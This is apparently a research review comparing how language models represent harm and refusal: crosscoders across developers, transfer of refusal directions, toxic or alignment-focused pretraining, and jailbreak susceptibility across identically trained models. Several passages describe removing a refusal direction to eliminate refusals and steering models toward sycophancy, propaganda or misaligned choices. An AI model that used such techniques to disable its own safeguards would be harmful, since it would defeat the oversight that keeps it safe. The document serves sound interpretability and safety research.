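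Some of the evidence for construction comes from text that the assistant doesn't write. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip decided the request. Heads meant a harmless task, and tails meant help poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. The post-trained model's preferences thus affected its predictions of the user's words, where it had no reason to be playing the Assistant.

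*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) finds that a similar bias in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct stayed flat from the base model through SFT and jumped at DPO. In OLMo 3 32B Think, which went through the same sequence of stages, the bias stayed near the base model's value throughout. DPO used ranked chat answers for the Instruct model and ranked reasoning for the Think model. Training on how an assistant should behave, rather than DPO itself, therefore seems to have added this bias.

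The base model gave even odds on the coin flip, so a character's preference for harmless tasks did not influence the whole text by default, and post-training did more than pick a character for the assistant's turns. A supporter of selection could still argue that the base model already knew characters with this preference, and that DPO made one of them influence the whole text. Marks and colleagues discuss such possibilities, including a model that acts like an author who arranges events around the Assistant, and think the coin-flip result doesn't settle much.

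The evidence on refusal is also mixed. OLMo's base model had no effective refusal direction before SFT, while Qwen's and Gemma's base models could already refuse. Gemma's chat-only latent for questions about the model's own experiences seems to be partly present in the base model. Post-training probably has the most to add to an assistant's knowledge that it is an AI and of what it cannot do, though recent base models were already trained on a great deal of text about chatbots.

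The few assistant traits that researchers have traced are better explained by post-training selecting features the base model already has. There is weaker evidence that the base model already contains the whole assistant character. A base model could represent helpfulness, caution and sarcasm separately without having a character that combines them as a released assistant does, and none of these experiments measured the combination. Lu and colleagues' role vectors come closest, but they were derived entirely from answers that post-trained models wrote. Repeating the analysis with answers that a base model wrote, including answers in the role of an AI assistant, would show whether it has a comparable character before post-training.

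## Comparing models from different developers

Models pretrained separately use different coordinates for their activations, so Lu and colleagues could compare the Assistant Axes of models from Google, Alibaba and Meta only by where characters fall along them. The same problem affects any comparison of how different developers' models represent harm or refusal. The weights of separately pretrained models also look unrelated.

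### Translating between two models' activations

Suppose one model represents harm along (1, 0) and politeness along (0, 1), and another does the reverse. Their harm directions have a cosine of 0, and adding the first model's harm direction to the second model's activations would make the second model more polite. But swapping one model's coordinates makes the two match exactly. Activation vectors in real models can also have different numbers of dimensions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 at each position and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B has 4,096, so the cosine between their directions is undefined.

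An affine map is a simple way to translate. Researchers run models A and B on the same texts, then fit a matrix M and a vector b so that

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

In the example, M swaps the two numbers and b is zero. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes how to translate steering vectors and probes with such a map. Adding a vector v to A's activation adds M v to the mapped activation, so the matching steering vector in B is M v, and b does not affect it. Translating a probe requires a map from B to A. If h_A ≈ N h_B + c, the score w · h_A is approximately (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · c, so the matching probe in B is Nᵀw. If the translated steering vector works in B, the direction has a similar effect in both models, but their representations need not be identical.

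Affine maps work fairly well between models of different sizes from one family. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested pairs from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They ran the lower layers of one model, translated the activations with an affine map and finished the run in the other model. On its own, Gemma 2 2B had a next-token loss of 2.52 nats and Gemma 2 9B had 2.36. Both stitched runs had higher loss than either model alone, at 2.73 from the 9B model into the 2B model and 3.28 from the 2B model into the 9B model.

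An SAE was also transferred from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B by mapping the 9B model's activations into the 2B model's activation space, applying the SAE and mapping the result back. It left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained, which was much better than a random SAE but much worse than one trained on the 9B model. Steering vectors that change the language of the answer transferred well for some languages and badly for others. In GPT-2, latents for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred more consistently than latents for meaning, which tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

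The models in each pair had the same developer, tokenizer and kind of training data, so these results aren't evidence about models from different developers. Some transfers failed even within one family, so a failed transfer alone doesn't show that two models represent different things.

### A crosscoder with reserved sections

A crosscoder learns a dictionary for both models at once, instead of translating one direction at a time. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to use one on models with different architectures. It compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. All four models were post-trained.

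Researchers must first match the two models' tokens, because their tokenizers may split the same text differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers matched the shortest stretches of tokens that spell the same text and kept each model's activation at the last token of each stretch. This worked for about 99% of a sample of 1,000 texts. They trained on 100 million of these activation pairs from the middle layers, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations.

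To offset the ordinary crosscoder's bias towards shared latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary before training starts. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, it had 131,072 latents. It reserved 5% of them (6,553) for Llama and 5% for Qwen, and the other 90% were available to both. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to a bilingual dictionary with separate sections for words that have no translation. The loss is

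loss = ‖h_A − Σ f_j d_j,A‖² + ‖h_B − Σ f_j d_j,B‖² + α × auxiliary loss

The first sum covers A's reserved latents, the second covers B's, and both include the shared latents. The auxiliary loss revives latents that have stopped activating. A latent reserved for A has no decoder vector for B, so B's error doesn't affect it during training.

The 90% of latents that are shared was therefore set in advance, so it doesn't measure how similar the models are. Another run reserved 1% of the latents for each model, which left 98% shared. If Llama and Qwen differed in only 100 features each, the 90% setting would still reserve 6,553 latents for each model. The remaining reserved latents would either stay inactive or represent features that both models have.

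### Tests on known differences

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the method on artificial data whose underlying concepts were known. They represented 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space and gave each of two artificial models 51 concepts that the other lacked. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random affine map to the second model's concepts. They counted a concept as found if some latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

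The new crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary one, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It usually produced more false positives too, some of them shared concepts that it had placed in a reserved section. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. False positives are a much bigger problem for measuring how alike two models are. In the artificial data, an affine map always connects the shared concepts exactly, which may not be true of Llama and Qwen.

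In a second test, the researchers checked whether the shared section lines up the two real models. They took directions for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour from Llama and found the ten shared latents closest to each by cosine similarity. They translated each direction into Qwen by averaging those latents' Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by the cosines. If only two latents were used, with cosines of 0.4 and 0.2 and Qwen vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the translated direction would be (0.4, 0.2) / 0.6 ≈ (0.67, 0.33).

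Steering Qwen with the translated vectors made it flatter users, write in a predatory tone or invent Nobel Prize winners, depending on the vector. No single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the original directions, so the transfer relied on combinations of latents. The evidence is sample answers from the two models, without ratings or a comparison with random vectors.

The third test gives each latent an exclusivity score. An affine map, trained separately from the crosscoder, converts the latent's vector for use in the other model. The researchers steer each model with its version of the vector on prompts such as "What's on your mind?", and Claude Opus 4.1 rates the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a latent whose effects don't transfer at all scores 5. The new crosscoder's reserved latents scored 5 more often than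 the most lopsided latents of an ordinary crosscoder, which often scored 1.

A score of 5 can also mean that the map failed. In one example, a Llama latent for floating islands made Llama write about island resorts, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen presumably has its own representation of islands. A random sample of latents that scored 5 included ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and traditional marriage customs in Qwen.

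The published formula for the score may add to the problem. It computes the translated vector as M d + b, but b should cancel for a steering vector, and Chen and colleagues leave it out. If the code follows the formula, b adds the same irrelevant component to every translated latent. That would be consistent with Qwen also repeating phrases about "the user" when steered with a legal-language latent, although steering a model too strongly can cause such loops too.

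### What the reserved latents control

The best-known results are five latents, each from a reserved section and each with an exclusivity score of 5.

| Model | Latent | Effect of strengthening it | Effect of weakening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese Communist Party alignment | Propaganda-like answers | More truthful answers about Tiananmen Square |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Chinese Communist Party alignment | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |
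| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Claims that the US is superior | Nothing interpretable |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Refuses a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts copyrighted text but mostly invents it |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | Claims to be ChatGPT | Not described |

Jiralerspong and Bricken steered the Qwen and Llama latents on 30 prompts each, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers. Strengthening the exceptionalism latent steadily raised Llama's rating for American exceptionalism while its answers stayed coherent, but Qwen's rating stayed at 20%, the lowest possible. Steering the Communist Party latent worked in both directions in Qwen and had almost no effect in Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found narrower Qwen latents for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries.

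The steering results are good evidence that these latents affect the models' answers. It is less clear how reliably the method finds them. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that the Communist Party latent appeared in all five runs of their crosscoder on Llama and Qwen, and the exceptionalism latent in four. But some of the matches are loose. In one run, the latent they counted as Communist Party alignment responds to authoritarian governments and censorship in general, and in another it responds to the governments of China and North Korea. The narrower latents for Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared in only two of the five runs.

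The researchers expected to find political latents because earlier work had shown that a DeepSeek model refuses questions on topics sensitive in China. They hadn't known about the copyright difference, so the copyright latent is better evidence that the method can find unexpected differences.

In both comparisons, the models behave differently on these topics. Qwen refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and Llama doesn't, while GPT-OSS often refuses requests for copyrighted text that the DeepSeek model tries to fulfil. The latents help to explain these differences, but they don't show that models with similar answers work differently inside.

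Jiralerspong and Bricken call Qwen's direction for Communist Party alignment "exclusive" because it has no direct linear counterpart in Llama. They don't claim that Llama lacks the concept. Anthropic adds that the method doesn't determine whether a feature came from deliberate training or was a side effect of the data.

DeepSeek made its model by post-training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base model, so the two models share their pretraining. The Communist Party latent could come from that pretraining, but both developers are Chinese and could also have trained similar answers into their assistants. Comparing the Qwen3-8B base model with a base model from elsewhere would help separate these explanations. Until then, finding the latent in the DeepSeek model is a weaker replication than finding it in a model with its own pretraining would be.

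### Similar refusals and separate latents

The reserved latents for harmful content are more relevant to behavioural convergence. More than 4,000 latents in each model's reserved section were interpretable, too many to inspect by hand, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 pick out those that seemed important for safety or ideology. It chose 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama, of which 157 and 272 respectively concern violence, hacking or sexual content.

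Many latents in one reserved section had near-duplicates in the other. Both sections contained latents for hacking instructions, sexually explicit text, dubious medical advice, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. The two models refused prompts on these subjects in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken list the duplicates as likely false positives, but suggest that the models may produce the same refusals through different internal mechanisms.

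If the second explanation is correct, it is direct evidence that models can come to behave alike while representing harm differently. The first is at least as plausible, because the crosscoder has to use its reserved latents for something. Harmful content is common enough in web text and chats that reserving a latent for it would lower one model's reconstruction error, even if the other model represents that content in a corresponding way. The dictionary would then contain two latents where one shared latent could have been enough.

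As a control to measure how often this happens, researchers could train the crosscoder on one model's activations and a randomly rotated copy of them. The two sets would contain the same features in different coordinates, so every active latent in a reserved section would be a false positive. If the harm duplicates between Llama and Qwen were no more common than duplicates in this control, they would not be evidence about the models.

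### Carrying refusal directions across five families

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested how well one model's refusal direction works in another, using 11 post-trained models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They computed each model's refusal direction as the difference in means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then transferred it to every other model with an affine map. They also transferred a direction for choosing correct answers and a probe that distinguishes positive from negative reviews.

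Their main measure is recovery, which compares the carried direction with the receiving model's own:

recovery = (effect of carried direction − no steering) / (effect of own direction − no steering)

If a model refuses no harmless requests without steering, 80% with its own refusal direction added, and 43% with the direction carried over from another model, the recovery is 43 / 80 = 54%. Armstrong and colleagues did not use Mistral as a receiving model for refusal because it refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with.

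| Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery, refusal | Recovery, TruthfulQA answers | Accuracy, review probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus prompts from the task | 102% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics only | 2% | 15% | 57.5% |
| No map, random direction | 1% | −6% | 52.2% |

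The receiving models' own review probes were 89.5% accurate. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. For refusal, the task prompts were harmful and harmless instructions, and 16 of each were enough to reach 102% recovery. The recovery was the same within and across model families.

The 102% is less impressive than it looks. A map that fits harmful and harmless prompts well must send model A's mean activation on harmful prompts close to model B's, and do the same for harmless prompts. It follows that

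M × (A's harmful mean − A's harmless mean) ≈ B's harmful mean − B's harmless mean

The right-hand side is B's own refusal direction, so fitting the map on these prompts almost gives it that direction. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the receiving model's own direction, built from the same 16 prompts of each kind, recovers 97%. They still take the transfer as evidence that the mechanism corresponds across models, but a map can fit two groups of prompts well without much correspondence.

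*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by allowing the map only to rotate activations, and refusal directions still transferred between different architectures. But a rotation can turn any direction into any other, so this restriction only partly solves the problem.

The 54% of the steering effect recovered using ordinary questions is better evidence, because that map was fitted without harmful instructions. Random directions recovered about 1%. The rest of the effect may have been lost because of the map rather than a difference between the models. If the prompts used to fit a map never vary along some direction, the regression cannot learn how to map it, and the carried vector shrinks towards zero. Armstrong and colleagues scored how well the prompts cover a given direction, from 0 to 1. Across all their refusal runs, recovery averaged 4% when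 coverage was below 0.8 and 99% when it was at least 0.95. The ordinary questions had a coverage of 0.88 for refusal.

Coverage also explains why a map can work on one subject and fail on another. A map fitted on one of nine subjects explained about 48% of the variance on new prompts from that subject, but on the other eight it did much worse than guessing the average activation. A single map fitted on all nine did almost as well on each subject as the map fitted only on that subject. Models from different developers may therefore look alike or different depending on the text used to fit the map between them.

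Armstrong and colleagues cite a less favourable result from a 2026 study by Syed, in which directions for misaligned behaviour, mapped across four model families, changed behaviour only about as much as random directions did. Their coverage results suggest one reason such transfers could fail, but they didn't rerun Syed's experiment.

If an affine map fitted on ordinary questions transfers much of the refusal direction between model families, as in the refusal study, the models probably share much of the structure behind refusals. That makes it more likely that the duplicate harm latents in Llama and Qwen are false positives. But two models could share a single, coarse refusal direction and still have different finer-grained features for hacking or medical advice.

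The refusal direction in this study also came from the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that models represent refusal rather than harm. Armstrong and colleagues didn't transfer a separate harm direction, so their results are better evidence about refusal than about harm. They also didn't test refusal in base models, so the shared refusal structure could come from pretraining on similar web text or from similar post-training.

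### Reading the answers instead

Comparing the insides of two models is worth the extra work only if it finds differences that comparing their answers wouldn't. Kempf and colleagues compared two automated ways of finding differences. In the first, a language model compares pairs of answers to the same 1,000 real user prompts and describes how they differ, then groups the descriptions and summarises each group as a hypothesis. In the second, a separate "reader" model processes the answers, and an SAE trained on the reader is used to find latents that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Neither method uses the activations of the models being compared, so the study doesn't test crosscoders.

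A language model then judged each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts where the behaviour it describes appears, and accuracy is the share of those prompts where the hypothesis is right about which model shows the behaviour. The hypothesis that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts).

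The two methods did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and how interesting their hypotheses were, but the language model's hypotheses were more general. Both methods found that the newer of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables more often, in 13.9% of answers instead of 0.7%. The language model described the use of tables to organise information, while the SAE method described the vertical bars and hyphens used to draw them. Only the language model detected that the model trained on financial advice gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

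Both methods missed the main change in a version of Gemma 2 9B that researchers had trained to assume the user is a woman. The model never stated this assumption in its answers to the 1,000 prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

A language model reading the models' answers would probably also find the differences over Tiananmen Square and copyright, if the prompts covered those subjects. Jiralerspong and Bricken didn't compare their crosscoder with this method, so it is unclear how much the crosscoder adds in these cases. Reading answers would reveal much less about how two assistants differ if they already answer alike. Any difference in how those assistants represent harm would be more like the hidden assumption in Gemma, and detecting it would require a method that works on activations and has a low false positive rate.

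## Models that differ only in pretraining data

Llama and Qwen differ in pretraining data, tokenizer, architecture and post-training, so comparing them can't show which of these causes their internal differences. Several groups have instead pretrained small models on different text and kept almost everything else the same, including the post-training. Researchers can use these models to test an inference from the superficial alignment hypothesis. If post-training changes a model's internals little, two base models that represent harm differently should still do so after the same post-training, even when their answers agree.

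### When a difference between bases survives

Suppose we can measure the distance D between two base models' representations of harm, and post-training moves the first model's representation by m₁ and the second's by m₂. By the triangle inequality,

distance after post-training ≥ D − m₁ − m₂

The difference between the bases is therefore certain to survive only if it is larger than the two changes combined, so "little" has to mean little compared with that difference.

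The same rule applies to angles between directions. Heidari and colleagues found that SFT rotated the evaluation-awareness direction in Olmo 3 7B by 44 degrees. If post-training rotated the harm directions in two models by as much, it could in principle close a gap of 88 degrees between them, and unrelated directions are only about 90 degrees apart. This worst case requires both directions to rotate towards each other. Unrelated rotations would almost never do that, but the same post-training might, if it adds the same feature to both models.

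For example, suppose that in shared coordinates one base model represents harm as (1, 0, 0) and the other as (0, 1, 0), so the cosine is 0. Post-training adds (0, 0, 3) to both, which gives (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). The inner product is 9 and both lengths are √10, so the cosine is now 0.9. The difference between the two vectors is still (1, −1, 0). Whether the models still represent harm differently therefore depends on whether we measure the cosine or the difference.

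The premise that post-training changes little often rests on the size of the weight update. This is weak support, because random updates of the same size ruined a model's mathematical ability. A very small edit can also have a large effect on behaviour. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) removed a single refusal direction from the weights of one layer. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to 0% in an OLMo model and from 100% to 0% in a Qwen model, but only from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model. Where the study checked, the edit left measures of moral comprehension essentially unchanged. This fits the inference, because behaviour changed while the representation largely stayed the same. SFT on OLMo 2 fits less well, because it changed how the model encodes negated statements. The premise may therefore hold for some properties and not others.

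The inference also needs the two bases to differ inside in the first place, which different pretraining data don't guarantee.

### Adding 4chan to the pretraining data

Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues studied how toxic pretraining data affects a model's internals and whether it makes toxicity easier to remove later.

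Their hypothesis concerns superposition, in which a network with more features than dimensions has to store them in overlapping directions. They define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement of feature i = the largest |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

Here each v is a direction of length 1. If the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.1 with cooking and 0.8 with politics, its entanglement is 0.8, and removing toxicity would also disturb politics.

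Li and colleagues first trained a toy transformer with a four-dimensional residual stream on 12 artificial features. Any 12 directions in four dimensions must include a pair with an overlap of at least √(8 / (11 × 4)) = 0.43, so some entanglement was unavoidable. When four of the features were rare in the training data, they were more entangled than the rest. Adding data for them lowered their entanglement towards the others' average of about 0.8.

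They then pretrained versions of OLMo-1B, which has 24 layers of 16 attention heads each. Every version saw the same amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web text, plus an amount of 4chan posts that rose from 0% to 25% in steps of 5%. Adding 4chan posts therefore didn't reduce the amount of clean text, but it did increase the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

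Li and colleagues compared how the model without 4chan data and the 25% model represented toxicity. They fitted a linear probe to each attention head's output at the last token of 8,960 short texts that people had rated for toxicity. On average, the probes were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate in the 25% model (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more of its heads reached high accuracy. Li and colleagues also looked for the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic words among these tokens for the model without 4chan data and 11 for the 25% model.

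The difference is small. Each probe had 1,792 test texts, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1 point. Averaging over 384 heads reduces the noise, but the heads aren't independent because they belong to the same network and process the same texts, so the interval is probably too narrow. The probes measure how well a head separates toxic from ordinary text, not how much toxicity overlaps with other features, so the claim that toxicity is less entangled in OLMo rests mostly on the toy model and on the steering results below.

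### How the OLMo models compared after detoxification

Li and colleagues compared several ways of making the models less toxic. For prompting, they instructed the model to be respectful. For steering, they shifted the activations of 30 attention heads along their toxicity directions, at one of three strengths. They used general instruction data for SFT and UltraFeedback, a collection of ranked answers, for DPO. The table compares the clean model with the one pretrained with 10% toxic data. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text measures how much each treatment damaged the model.

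| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
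| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained with toxic data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment and less toxic after every treatment. Steering at the higher strengths damaged it more than it damaged the clean model, so the two should be compared at equal loss. On ToxiGen, weak steering left it less toxic than strong steering left the clean model, at a much lower loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, its advantage disappeared at a loss of about 2.85, where its toxicity score was 14.3 and the clean model's was 13.3. Li and colleagues also chose 10% toxic data because it gave the best steering results on one of these tests, which somewhat biases the comparison in that model's favor. Above 10%, toxicity after steering rose again.

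The DPO row shows that the same training lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score by 2.5 points and the other model's by 22. This reversed the order of the two models and left a slightly wider gap than before, so the pretraining data still had an effect after post-training. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model with a better concept of toxicity can suppress it more effectively. This is plausible, but testing it would require measurements inside the DPO models.

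The SFT row is closest to the case in the inference. After the same SFT, the two models' toxicity scores differed by about 2 points or less on both tests, although one had been trained on a large amount of 4chan. Probes on these two models could show whether they still represented toxicity differently, but Li and colleagues probed only the base models. The toxic model they probed was also trained on 25% toxic data, while their SFT and DPO results stop at 20%. The experiment shows a modest internal difference before post-training and similar behaviour after it, but in different pairs of models.

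### Harm probes before and after the same post-training

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, probed models before and after an identical post-training step. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied how harmful web text entered the data. The methods came from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which rewrites harmful passages to explain the danger while keeping the information, for example as a conversation between a parent and a middle-school child. The data also included invented requests paired with refusals and, for some models, a special tag scattered through harmful documents.

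These interventions began at the start of pretraining, 20% of the way through, 60% of the way through, or never. Until they began, the model trained only on safe text. Every model then went through the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples. Sam and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from the first, middle and last layers to separate safe from unsafe web documents.

Earlier interventions made safe and unsafe text easier to separate in both the base and instruction-tuned models. The effect was slight without the tags and larger with them, and separation was best in the last layer. Identical post-training therefore did not erase this difference between the base models.

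The tags make this result less surprising. To predict when a tag for harmful content will appear, a model must represent harmfulness up to the last layer, where it makes its predictions. The probes test for nearly the same distinction, since their labels come from an AI judge's safety scores for pretraining documents. The slight effect without tags is better evidence about how harmful text in general shapes a model, but models with earlier interventions also saw more rewritten text and refusals.

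The models with the most separable representations also weren't always the safest. With ordinary text generation, the safest instruction-tuned models were those whose interventions began partway through pretraining, although the probes worked best on those that had them from the start. With a decoding method that used the tags to discard risky continuations, the models with interventions from the start were also the safest. A difference in representation between two models can thus have little effect on their answers until a decoding method uses it.

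Sam and colleagues' tests of internals measured only how well probes separate harm, which is a limited way to compare representations. Two models could have equally accurate probes that rely on different cues, or one model could separate harm better than the other along essentially the same direction. To check whether the directions match, researchers could translate one model's harm direction into the other's coordinates and test it there, as Armstrong and colleagues did for refusal in models from different developers.

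### Differences that some post-training hides

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a similar set of matched models, with 3 billion parameters and pretrained on 500 billion tokens. The reflections by the desired character appeared throughout pretraining in some models, and only near the end or not at all in others. All the models then went through the same SFT.

The only intervention inside the resulting assistants was removing the refusal direction. This broke refusals in every model, but the models that had seen the reflections from the start kept their lead on a test of the character's values and on moral dilemmas about AI. So all the assistants depended on a refusal direction to refuse, but the difference in their values didn't depend on it. The intervention doesn't show where in the models that difference is.

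In another experiment, the researchers removed every SFT example that cited certain articles of the character's written constitution. A model whose pretraining data included reflections from the start still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never cited them. The first model must therefore have learned these citations in pretraining.

Whether the base difference was visible also depended on the type of SFT. The advantage on the AI dilemmas appeared when the SFT answers were in the character's own style, but largely disappeared when SFT used the source datasets' original answers to the same prompts. Two assistants can therefore give similar answers on a test even though their base models differ enough to diverge under other training. This doesn't prove that the difference was still present in the assistants after ordinary SFT, because each SFT run started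 from the base model. Retraining those assistants on answers in the character's style would be a better test.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a larger set of 6.9-billion-parameter models but measured only their behaviour. One model was trained on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving well for one model and badly for the other. Before post-training, the model given examples of good behaviour chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for the model trained only on ordinary text. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, these rates were 9% and 34%, respectively.

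The model with the bad examples is a better candidate for studying hidden differences. Its base version was trained on more than 5 billion extra tokens about misaligned AIs, yet on scenarios unrelated to its synthetic documents it chose the misaligned action 40% of the time, the same rate as the ordinary base model. On scenarios the documents did cover, it was slightly more misaligned than the ordinary model before post-training and less misaligned afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, much as Li and colleagues argue for toxicity. Tice and colleagues released the models partly so that others could compare their internals, and they list model diffing as future work.

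Filtering can also cause a simpler difference, a gap in knowledge. Tice and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* (2025) among the studies showing that strict filtering can leave a model ignorant of a chosen technical topic. Post-training can't be expected to fill such a gap if its data don't cover the topic.

### A second run on the same data

Another problem with comparing models pretrained on different data is that two pretraining runs on the same data also produce different models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much this affects refusals. They took 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three runs per dataset. They gave every model the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, and recorded how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to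 refuse each of about 3,200 disguised harmful requests.

| What two post-trained models share | Average correlation of non-refusal rates |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

The correlations are corrected for noise from sampling only 20 answers per request. Changing the run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. Chang and colleagues also repeated one run with the same random seed on their own hardware. The new models matched the original barely more closely than models from different seeds did, so tiny numerical differences during pretraining seem enough to change the pattern of refusals.

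The data mattered more for how often a model failed to refuse overall. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variation between models in that rate, though the interval was wide, from 12% to 70%. The 25 datasets differ in their sources, filtering and mixing. A deliberate change, such as adding 4chan posts, might have a larger effect on which requests a model refuses.

These results support part of the inference, because something specific to each base model survived identical post-training and still affected its answers. The correlations can't show whether this difference was in how the model represented harm, how it linked harm to refusal, or how it processed disguised requests.

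They also mean that a difference between two models with different pretraining data may have nothing to do with the data. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition because each took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics card. A gap as large as 45% against 9% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 0.9-point gap between Li and colleagues' probes might be. An internal comparison would need at least two runs per dataset, probed before and after post-training. The same models would provide a control for the crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken used to look for features exclusive to one developer's model. If the crosscoder found as many exclusive harm features between two runs on the same data as between runs on different data, the pretraining data would not explain them.
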